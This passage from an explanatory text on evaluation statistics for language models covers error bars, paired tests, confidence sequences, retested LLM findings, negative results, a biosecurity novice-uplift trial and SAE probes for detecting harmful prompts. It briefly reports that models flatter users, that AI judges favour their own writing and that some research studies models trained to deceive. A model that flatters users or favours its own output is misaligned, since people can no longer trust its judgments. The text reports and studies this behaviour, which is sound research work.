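| 100 | ±9.8 | ±9.0 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.0 | ±2.6 |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.0 | ±1.3 |

At a score of 70%, a benchmark needs about 8,000 questions to give a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point, and many benchmarks have fewer. Leaderboards often rank models by differences of less than one point.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brings these standard methods together for language models. It treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, so the confidence interval has a width even for a model that always gives the same answers. A reader who cares only about those 500 questions can ignore that part of the uncertainty, but most people who quote a benchmark score want to know how good the model is at mathematics or coding in general.

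### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose models A and B both answer the same 500 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 330 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 110 |

A scores 370/500, or 74%, and B scores 350/500, or 70%. An analyst who treats these as two separate samples adds the two variances together:

SE = √((0.74 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.30)/500) = 0.028.

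The 4-point gap then has an interval of −1.6 to 9.6 points, which includes zero.

But the models agree on 440 of the questions, and those questions can't favour either of them. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question: +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average difference is (40 − 20)/500 = 0.04, the same as before. The average of the squared differences is (40 + 20)/500 = 0.12, so the variance is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184, and

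SE = √(0.1184/500) = 0.015.

The interval is now 1.0 to 7.0 points, and A looks better than B. An analyst using separate samples would need about 1,700 questions for each model to get an interval this narrow.

Readers can't compute the paired interval from the published accuracies alone. They need the result for every question, or at least the four counts in the table. The same 74% and 70% could have come from 120 questions that only A solved and 100 that only B solved. The paired interval would then be −1.8 to 9.8, slightly wider than the unpaired one, because the two models would have tended to succeed on different questions. Miller recommends the paired analysis whenever two models take the same test, and it requires no extra model runs.

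### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume that every question provides independent evidence. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage of text, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. With groups of m questions and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 500 questions come in groups of five and ρ is 0.5, the factor is 3. The 500 questions then give about as much precision as 167 independent ones, and the interval for a 70% score widens from ±4 points to ±7.

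Miller suggests clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation between related questions from the data. On some popular evaluations, Miller found that they were more than three times as large as naive standard errors. The invented team should worry about this too, because ten statements about Paris don't give ten independent tests of whether a probe detects truth.

### Random seeds and reasoning benchmarks

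Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. How much this changes the score depends on the questions. A model that always solves the same 15 of 30 problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on every run. A model with an even chance on each of the 30 also averages 50%, but its score has a standard deviation of 9.1 points between runs. Two runs of this second model that differ only in the seed will differ by at least three problems, or 10 points, about half the time.

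Averaging over K runs reduces only this second kind of variation:

SE² = (V + W/K)/n,

where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and W is the average variance between runs on the same question. For the first model, W is zero and even a thousand runs would leave the standard error at 9.1 points. For the second, V is zero and ten runs bring it down to 2.9.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) examines how this affects published claims about models trained to reason through mathematics problems. AIME 2024, a popular test for such models, has 30 problems from an American school competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Scores were sensitive to the random seed, sampling settings, prompt format, hardware and software.

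They then evaluated the models again under one standard set-up and averaged the results over several seeds. Most of the reinforcement-learning methods, which reward a model for correct answers, produced only modest improvements, far smaller than originally claimed. These methods also tended to overfit, particularly on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions, generalised more consistently. The results cover particular methods on the models of early 2025, so they don't settle how well reinforcement learning works in general. They do show that a gain of several points on 30 problems, from one run of each model, was very weak evidence.

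Rerunning a finished model with different seeds also doesn't show how well the same training method would have worked a second time. Testing that requires varying the seeds in training, as Reimers and Gurevych did in 2017.

### Where the usual interval fails

The ±1.96 formula relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. With few observations the approximation can be poor, and it gets worse as scores approach 0% or 100%. If the invented team's 98% means 49 correct out of 50, the formula gives an interval of 94.1% to 101.9%. If a model solves all 30 problems in a set, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%.

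Suppose a model's true success rate is 95% and the test has 30 problems. The model will solve all 30 about 21% of the time, and the interval will then have zero width and miss the true rate. Across all repetitions of the test, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 78% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) made this objection to Miller's approach in a paper whose title is also its advice, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. They recommend Bayesian intervals or better classical ones. The Wilson interval is a classical option that takes one line of code:

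(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6% for 49 correct out of 50, and from 88.6% to 100% for 30 out of 30. With 1,960 correct out of 2,000, both methods give about 97.4% to 98.6%, so the choice between them no longer matters.

The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests. Both papers recommend error bars on evaluations, and Miller's advice on pairing and clustering doesn't depend on the bell curve. But small tests are common, because difficult problems are expensive to write and long agent tasks expensive to run, so the correction applies to many of the results people care most about.

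### Checking the results during a run

An ordinary interval also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance, or at least didn't choose it by looking at the results. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator stops as soon as the difference becomes significant. With a single check at the end, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. It rises to about 8% with two evenly spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% if the evaluator can keep adding tests and checking without limit.

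Checking results repeatedly during a study need not be dishonest. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interpretability work as naturally sequential, since researchers monitor results, adjust their test sets and look for counterexamples. It proposes using a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of covering the true value at all sample sizes simultaneously. A researcher can then check the results after each test and stop at any point without losing that coverage.

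The simplest version divides the permitted 5% of error among all possible stopping points. Writing δ for 0.05, test number n receives a share of

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

and the shares add up to exactly δ. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n tests is the average score plus or minus √(ln(2/δₙ)/2n). After 2,000 tests that comes to ±0.070. The same kind of bound would give ±0.030 if the researcher had committed to 2,000 tests and looked once, so permission to keep looking costs more than a doubling of the width.

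Asiaee's better version uses imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the scores will differ from m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval contains every m for which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly for wrong values of m, and the interval becomes much narrower.

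He tried both versions on circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The model's task is to predict "Mary" after prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In each test, he corrupted the prompt, restored the activations of the circuit's heads from a clean run and measured what share of the lost behaviour returned.

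| Heads in circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests to establish at least 0.90, simple version | Same, betting version | Tests to establish at least 0.95, betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | more than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | more than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 tests, the betting intervals were about ±0.005, which is narrow enough to separate 7 heads from 13 but too wide to rank 9 against 13, whose estimates differ by only 0.002. Asiaee compared two methods of simplifying a small image classifier on the same tests and estimated a difference of 0.033. The simple interval was ±0.067 and included zero, while the betting interval was ±0.016 and excluded it.

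He checked the guarantee by running each set-up 500 times on the image classifier. In one set-up, he looked at the results after every 10 tests and stopped at the first apparent exclusion. The simple intervals always covered the true value, which means they were wider than necessary. The betting intervals covered it in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the set-up and on which of three confidence levels he was aiming for. He reports that their coverage never fell below the promised level.

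Searching for failures can also bias the estimated failure rate. Suppose 10% of possible tests are hard, and the model fails half of the hard tests and none of the easy ones. The true failure rate is 5%, but a researcher who notices the pattern and draws half the tests from the hard group will measure 25%. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each test by its probability under the original sampling plan divided by its probability under the new one. Each hard test then counts for 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the estimate returns to 5%. In his experiments, concentrating on suspected failures was no faster than random sampling at confirming that a method worked well, and was often slower.

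A researcher who picks the best of many candidates still needs to correct for that selection. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to do this, and divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. For its 20 accuracies, the invented team would use 99.75% intervals, which are about 54% wider than 95% ones. Even a careful interval covers only the metric and the population of tests that the researcher has declared. One simplified image classifier in Asiaee's study agreed with the original 99% of the time under mild interference with its internal units and 69% of the time under strong interference. A reader could not have inferred either number from an interval around the other, so uncertainty from such analysis choices needs separate treatment.

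### When later studies retest a claim

Effect sizes also let a later study measure how much of an earlier effect remains, rather than only confirm or deny it. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each claim, they computed a relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means there is no effect. They fitted a trend line across the models' release dates and took its value at 30 September 2026. They counted claims at 0.2 or below as expired.

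| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

The expired claims mostly describe mistakes that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of a long text and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Claims about models' preferences have held up better, and all three of the strengthened claims are of this kind. Models that judge text now favour their own writing more than before, models' praise follows the user's preferences more closely, and the random numbers models generate are less evenly spread.

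One of the retested papers, Walters and Wilder (2023), found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that fabricated citations were now rare, although some models still produced them. If the original paper had reported only that ChatGPT invents citations, the retest could only have confirmed that some models still do. Because the paper reported a rate, readers can tell that most of the effect has gone.

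Reporting effect sizes also helps readers track smaller changes. Philippe Laban and his team found that models lose accuracy when a user spreads a task over several messages instead of putting everything in one. A second study found a loss of 33% on models from GPT-5 onward, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, so about 85% of the original effect remains. Without the first figure, the second study could have shown only that the problem still exists. Without confidence intervals, a reader can't tell how much of the 6-point change is noise.

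Like other relative figures, a relative effect size can obscure how large the absolute effect still is. One fifth of 55% is 11%, so a claim would count as expired once the trend fell to 11%, even though one citation in nine would still be fake. A claim can also expire while the effect remains strong in some individual models, because expiry depends on the trend line.

The 44% should also have a confidence interval, which would be about ±14 points if the 50 claims were a random sample of published findings. They are not, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited claims, and developers may work hardest to fix famous failures. The results also appeared online without peer review, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* notes in its summary of a report in *Nature*. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, considers the faster publication an advantage,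 because months of review might have made these findings out of date too.

### Expired, or never true

A claim expires when it was true of the models tested but is not true of current ones. Walters and Wilder's 55% remains true of the version of ChatGPT they used, but the general statement that language models behave this way expires, and authors often make that general statement. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper which concluded that doctoral students outperform "GAI" (generative AI) on certain questions, though it had tested only GPT-4o, from 2024. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes how a dated result similarly becomes "Large language models achieve 68%", and recommends that authors name the system they tested and date the claim. Faster publication alone doesn't solve the problem. One paper in its sample was published only three days after acceptance,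 but the newest model tested was already about 287 days old.

Other claims were never true, or were never as large as published. A retest on new models alone can't distinguish these from claims that have expired. For example, the training method from the previous section has a true gain of 2 points and an average published gain of 5.0. A flawless retest would measure a gain of 2 points, giving a relative effect size of 0.4. The claim would seem to have weakened even if nothing about the models had changed. Telling these cases apart requires rerunning the original test on the original model.

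| Original model today | Newer models | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at its published size | Little or no effect | The claim has expired |
| Effect smaller than published | Equally small effect | The first estimate was too high |
| No effect | No effect | The claim was probably never true |
| No longer available | Little or no effect | Expiry and original error are both possible |

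The last row is common, because companies withdraw old models. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own study, which had asked language models to extract the structure of prompts. By 17 August 2026, ten of the study's fifteen models could no longer be queried, but the researchers could still reassess their conclusions from the outputs they had kept. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions they audited still had strong support, and they found all six failures without collecting new data. The original data had never supported those six well enough. They had not expired, since no newer model was involved.

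## Negative results and what they show

A negative result is one that fails to support the effect or improvement a study looked for. Researchers use the term for at least four different findings, and each justifies a different conclusion.

### Four findings under one name

Suppose a training method needs more compute, and a developer would adopt it only if it raised a benchmark score by at least 2 points. Two points is then the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change someone's decision. A research team compares models trained with and without the method and estimates a difference of −0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.5. The whole interval lies well below 2, so the team has good evidence that any gain is too small to justify the method, and the developer can drop it.

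Another team also estimates −0.2 points, but its interval runs from −9 to 8.6. This result is inconclusive because a gain or a loss of 8 points would fit the data. Both teams can truthfully write "we found no significant improvement", so a reader who sees only that sentence can't tell whether the method failed a thorough test or was barely tested.

A failed replication is a repeat study that doesn't find the original effect. It doesn't refute the original just because the original result is significant and the repeat's isn't. Suppose the original study reported a gain of 5 points (interval 1 to 9) and the repeat finds 1 point (interval −3 to 5). The two estimates differ by 4 points, with an interval of −1.7 to 9.7, and chance could easily account for that. A larger repeat that found 0.5 points (interval −0.5 to 1.5) would conflict with the original, because the difference would then be 4.5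 points, with an interval of 0.4 to 8.6.

Finally, a method can work but perform worse than a baseline. If it raises accuracy from 60% to 71% and a simpler method raises it to 74%, the new method has a large effect but is still the worse choice. With enough data, this result is clear evidence that the new method is less accurate, rather than a failure to detect a difference.

### Equivalence tests and power

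A significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference. A non-significant result doesn't confirm that assumption, because a tiny study will rarely reach significance even when there is a difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher assumes that the difference is at least 2 points in one direction or the other, and needs enough data to reject that. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a gain of 2 points or more and one against a loss of 2 points or more, each with a 5% error rate. If both reject, the researcher can call the methods equivalent for practical purposes. This comes to the same thing as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2. (The interval is 90% because each test allows 5% of error at its own end.)

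Here are the two teams' results, assuming each tested two models on separate sets of questions and both models score about 70%. The p-value for no difference is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good.

| | Large study | Small study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per model | 33,000 | 210 |
| Estimated difference | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 95% interval | −0.9 to 0.5 | −9.0 to 8.6 |
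| 90% interval | −0.8 to 0.4 | −7.6 to 7.2 |
| p-value for no difference | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| p-value for equivalence within 2 points | below 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Chance of detecting a true 2-point gain | over 99% | 7% |

The ordinary p-value is higher in the small study, so a reader who treated a high p-value as proof of no effect would trust that study more, even though it provides almost no information.

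The last row shows each study's power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. The small study had a 7% chance of detecting the gain the developer cares about, so its negative result is very weak evidence against that gain. Reaching the conventional 80% power would take about 8,200 questions per model, though usually fewer with a paired comparison.

An effect can also be statistically significant but negligible. The half-point improvement in the previous section had an interval of 0.1 to 0.9, which excludes zero, but by this developer's standard the improvement is too small to be worth adopting.

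The value of an equivalence test depends on its margin, which has to be based on the decision the study will inform rather than on the data. The second team could declare the two methods equivalent if it set its margin at 8 points after seeing its results. In some safety studies, only effects in one direction matter. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model makes a dangerous task easier needs to rule out large increases, but doesn't need to rule out that the model makes the task harder.

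### A trial with laboratory novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. Biosecurity researchers worry that language models could help untrained people with dangerous laboratory work. Models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't involve handling cells.

The trial enrolled 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers. The staff who judged the samples didn't know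 which group had produced them.

Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as the primary endpoint, the main outcome on which they would judge the trial. In the language-model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

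In relative terms, this is inconclusive. The interval includes both a 75% reduction in the success rate and an increase to 2.5 times. It also includes the ratio of about 2.1 that the team assumed in its power calculation, based on success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

The trial was more informative in absolute terms. A Wilson interval for 4 out of 77 runs from about 2% to 13%, so the language-model group's true rate under these conditions was far below 40%. Combining the Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a difference of between roughly −10 and +7 percentage points, which rules out both the planned increase of 21.6 points and the 15-point increase that subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted. The absolute and relative results are compatible because a small rate can still be small after being multiplied by two and a half.

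An increase of up to 7 points is negligible only if it falls below the smallest effect of interest, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful help to a novice. Seven extra successes per hundred novices would seem trivial in a course evaluation, but might not to a biosecurity official. An equivalence test needs the smallest effect of interest as its margin. Without one, the conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion depends on what the reader considers substantial.

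The trial was large enough under its planning assumptions, which implied that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than the pilot work suggested. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling. These figures are useful because they are based on hypothetical effects; power calculated from the observed effect would add no information beyond the p-value.

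Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the earlier interval's by coincidence) and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. For the three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32, whereas the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the statistical model combines information across tasks, and the language-model group did better on four of the five.

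If pooling the tasks is reasonable, this supports the claim that a modest benefit is more likely than not. It doesn't show that language models raise success by 42%, because the interval also includes zero benefit and some harm. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a registered analysis.

Someone reporting selectively could use either figure. A developer who wanted to reassure the public could write that novices with chatbots completed the work less often than novices without them. Someone campaigning for restrictions could write that chatbots made success 1.4 times as likely, or could pick the cell-culture task, where 80% of regular attenders with language models succeeded against 62% without. The cell-culture difference is significant (p = 0.025), but it excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it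 is one of eight comparisons (four tasks in two populations). With everyone included, the rates were 69% and 55% (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues give both the primary result and the pooled estimate, with its interval, in the abstract, so anyone who reads the whole abstract will see both.

Other evidence shows why the trial shouldn't be taken as a general finding that language models don't help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology problems they could solve at a computer from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The laboratory trial also covers only the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier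 models could do.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted a negative result about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method they had put a lot of work into. They had trained and published many SAEs, as had much of their field. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts against which to check the directions an SAE finds, so the team tested whether SAEs could do something useful that anyone could score without reference to interpretability.

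The team chose the task of detecting whether a user's prompt has a harmful purpose. The detector had to work on prompts from different sources than its training data, including some with disguises absent from that data. The baseline was an ordinary linear probe on the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful directions should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data than a probe that can use the whole activation.

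The team trained on 4,046 prompts, validated on 1,014 and tested on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single SAE direction didn't fit even the training data well. Detectors that combined about 20 directions did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little conversation, so it trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

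To measure what the SAEs lose, the team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of each activation instead of the activation itself. The probe's AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where the share of wrongly ordered pairs of prompts rose from about one in a thousand to about one in twenty. If the team had reported only the familiar prompts, it could have claimed that its SAEs preserve almost everything.

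The SAE detector lost to a baseline probe that scored 0.999, so the task could not have shown SAEs doing noticeably better. Smith and colleagues had allowed for this by counting a close result as encouraging if the SAE detector worked differently from the probe. They also can't say why the SAEs fell short. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, the SAEs may have missed the right directions, or they may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. The first explanation would be a problem for SAEs in general, whereas better training might fix the others.

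The team stopped prioritising basic SAE research and moved towards other topics, such as comparing models before and after further training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It says the probing result alone wouldn't have justified the change. Three other groups had found SAEs disappointing at probing, at making models forget information and at steering their behaviour, and the team thought a breakthrough would have produced more clear successes by then. It still expects SAEs to be useful in some situations, but thinks the field has over-invested in them.

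One of those groups, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), tested many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that SAE probes sometimes beat the alternatives on individual datasets. But adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on those methods alone. In a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group recalls that promising results kept disappearing once it had found a strong baseline, although it "really wanted SAEs to win". Weak baselines, like those McGreivy and Hakim found in fluid simulation, would have turned these negative results into positive ones.

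The case for SAEs rests partly on positive results from other studies. Kantamneni and colleagues cite studies in which SAEs helped remove bias from a classifier, identify undesirable features in a model trained on human preferences, and stop a model producing a certain kind of code. They object that each study examines a single example and that the baselines vary in rigour. In a study from Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, using each direction's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues discuss this result but saw little benefit from the same technique, perhaps because the relevant information in their task collects at the end of the prompt.

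The SAEs' loss to linear probes on tasks with labels is weak evidence about how useful SAEs are for exploring data without labels. A linear probe needs labelled examples of whatever it is supposed to find, while a researcher can browse an SAE's directions without knowing what to look for. When the DeepMind team did this with its own data, it found that one of the best directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler tools, so this example doesn't prove that SAEs are necessary.

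### The argument for publishing failures

Smith and colleagues published their findings as a collection of notes that they didn't consider a good fit for a paper. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that machine learning should give such results a regular place in its conferences and journals. Put as a series of premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many attempts at a new method fail, and few of the failures reach print.
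2. Researchers who don't know about a failure may repeat it.
3. Readers who see mostly successes overestimate how well methods work.
4. Understanding why something failed can lead to a better method.
5. These benefits are worth more than the time people spend writing, reviewing and reading the reports.

Therefore researchers should write up more of their negative results, and reviewers should accept good ones.

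There is direct evidence that failures go unpublished, at least in social science. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study by Franco and colleagues of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results. Those results never reached reviewers, so changing what journals accept would help only if researchers heard about the change and believed it.

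The claim about duplicated work is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for machine learning. Karl and colleagues infer from the size of the field, more than 4,000 papers a month in 2023, that people must be repeating each other's failures. The claim about overestimation is better supported by the arithmetic of the significance filter and the counts from fluid simulation.

Karl and colleagues give two famous examples of the benefits of understanding failure. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues analysed why a popular kind of network had trouble learning from events far back in a sequence, and three years later other researchers designed a network to avoid the problem. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues described how tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and a research area grew from that work. But both papers exposed weaknesses in existing methods, and Karl and colleagues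 acknowledge that such papers already get published more easily than reports of new methods that didn't work. The examples therefore do little to support publishing reports of failed new methods, which need that support most.

Their definition of a negative result is also too broad for their purpose. They count any study that can't reject the hypothesis of no improvement, which groups the large study in the table above with the small one. They distinguish the two only through a requirement stated elsewhere, that experiments be precise enough to give confident results.

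Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks, and writing, reviewing and reading an account of its failure take a total of 2 weeks. The account saves more time than it takes if it prevents, on average, more than one sixth of a repeated project. This is likely when many teams are pursuing the same idea, but unlikely when nobody else would have tried it. A wrong account can also lead a team to abandon a method that would have worked. The most likely source of that mistake is an inconclusive study titled "X does not improve Y".

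### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried registered reports, a format that removes the reward for positive results. Reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Ordinary preregistration doesn't include a commitment to publish.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An excess of positive results*, compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports. According to Lee, they found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 registered reports. The difference of 52 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 40 to 64, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

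Publication bias may not account for all 52 points. Researchers chose the format themselves, and they may choose it for hypotheses they doubt, such as findings they suspect won't replicate. Such hypotheses would fail more often in any journal. The format also makes it harder to adjust an analysis until something becomes significant, so the comparison can't separate outcome reporting bias from publication bias. The 44% figure is also not the natural success rate of psychological hypotheses, let alone of ideas in machine learning.

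O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related fields with two ordinary papers, and looked at all the hypotheses in each paper. On average, registered reports found at least partial support for 46% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% for ordinary papers. This gap is still large, though smaller than the 52 points Scheel and colleagues found. The matching may not explain the difference between the two studies, because they counted different things. O'Mahony leaves open what causes the gap. She also found that papers with more supported hypotheses attracted more citations, even among registered reports, so a guarantee of publication doesn't remove every reward for a positive result.

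A comparison of research quality has the same limitation. In the Center for Open Science's *Initial Evidence That Registered Reports Are Associated With Greater Research Rigor*, Tim Errington, a lead author, points out that causal conclusions are less certain because the researchers did not randomly assign studies to the format.

Registration also works only if researchers follow the plan. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a review by Clayson's team of preregistered studies and registered reports in brain-wave research. Of the 92 that had led to published papers, only 15 fully followed the registered plan. Departing from the plan need not mean misconduct, since equipment breaks and plans turn out to be unworkable, but readers of a "preregistered" study still have to compare the plan with the paper.

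### Cheap failures, broken code and tired reviewers

If a field rewarded all negative results, it would get a great many of them, because anyone can invent a method that doesn't work. To address this, Karl and colleagues say reviewers should look for negative results that are surprising and come with an analysis of the cause. The DeepMind result would meet both criteria. But selecting for surprise is risky, because a surprising failure is more likely than an expected one to come from a mistake. It also still means choosing papers by their results. Registered reports avoid both problems because reviewers decide whether to accept a study before the experiment is run.

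A negative result may also mean only that the researchers implemented the method badly or didn't tune it enough. Karl and colleagues answer that positive results have similar weaknesses, since a small gain may come from lucky settings or favourable datasets. That's true, but the symmetry is incomplete. Most programming errors make a method perform worse, so an error is a more likely explanation for a failure than for a success. (There are exceptions, such as accidentally training on the test data.)

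A negative result is more convincing if the team shows that its code works where it ought to. A team reporting that a new kind of probe fails on translations could first reproduce its published accuracy on city locations. Smith and colleagues took a related precaution when they retrained their SAEs on chat data, in several ways, before concluding that SAEs had underperformed. This answers the obvious objection that the SAEs needed training on chat data, though an untried variant might still have done better.

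Reviewers already have a heavy workload. Lee reports that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 7,000 submissions in 2024 and nearly 20,000 in 2026. Some of the proposals from Karl and colleagues would add to that workload, such as a two-stage review in which reviewers first read a version of the paper without the results. This would keep reviewers from favouring positive outcomes, but researchers would already know their results and could choose not to submit failures.

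Other proposals require much less work. Papers about successful methods could include a short section on failed attempts, and competition winners could describe theirs, as one image-recognition contest encouraged them to do in 2022. Reviewers wouldn't have to judge any additional papers. Karl and colleagues advise against giving such sections extra credit in review, because authors might start to invent failures. They also don't want negative results to make up most of what the field publishes.

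### Failures that language models can read

Lee argues that language models have strengthened the case for reporting negative results. When people had to search the reports themselves, finding a record of someone else's failure could take more work than trying the idea, so leaving failures unpublished made some sense. A language model can search thousands of short reports quickly. In the example above, that raises the chance that a write-up taking 2 weeks prevents a 12-week repeat.

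Lee also argues that models trained on a literature full of successes may overestimate how often research ideas work, and that published failures would be a large new source of training text to correct this. Many reviewers apparently use language models, and Lee argues that these models need examples of failed research to recognise weak work. As evidence that failures are useful training data, Lee cites a study by Toniato and colleagues in which adding failed chemical reactions improved a model's predictions. However, records of reactions are much more uniform than accounts of failed research projects, and Lee acknowledges that experience that helps a senior scientist may not help a language model when it is written down.

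Language models also make it easier to produce failed experiments. An automated system could run a thousand badly tuned experiments and write them all up. Lee warns that large numbers of unfiltered reports might be worse than the current lack of them, and proposes labelling failures by type: flawed methods, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which of the two applies. Sound null results would nearly always be worth recording, but flawed methods only where others are likely to make the same mistake.

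The labels need revision. Lee classes an underpowered sample as a flawed method, so the primary result of the laboratory trial would fall in the category least worth publishing. Yet that trial ruled out the large increase that experts had forecast, and showed later researchers how low the success rate is. A person or a language model would learn more from an estimate with its interval than from any of the three labels, and each reader could apply their own smallest effect of interest.

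Lee acknowledges that the central claims are untested. One proposed experiment would have language models predict which of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials succeeded, based on their starting details, and check whether the predictions are too optimistic. Another would give the models records of related trials, using only successes, only failures, or both, with and without an analysis of the causes. Lee expects records of successes alone to make the predictions worse. For now, the argument about search is the strongest of the three because it requires only that a relevant report exists and that a model can find it.

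## Variance explained and what it misses

One measure of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is variance explained, or R², the share of the variation in a model's activations that the SAE reproduces. R² is easy to calculate for any SAE because it needs no labelled data. But an SAE with a high R² can miss most of the features researchers wanted it to find. It can also fail to reproduce a part of the activations that accounts for very little variance but controls what the model does.

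### Calculating R²

The formula is

R² = 1 − (residual variation / total variation).

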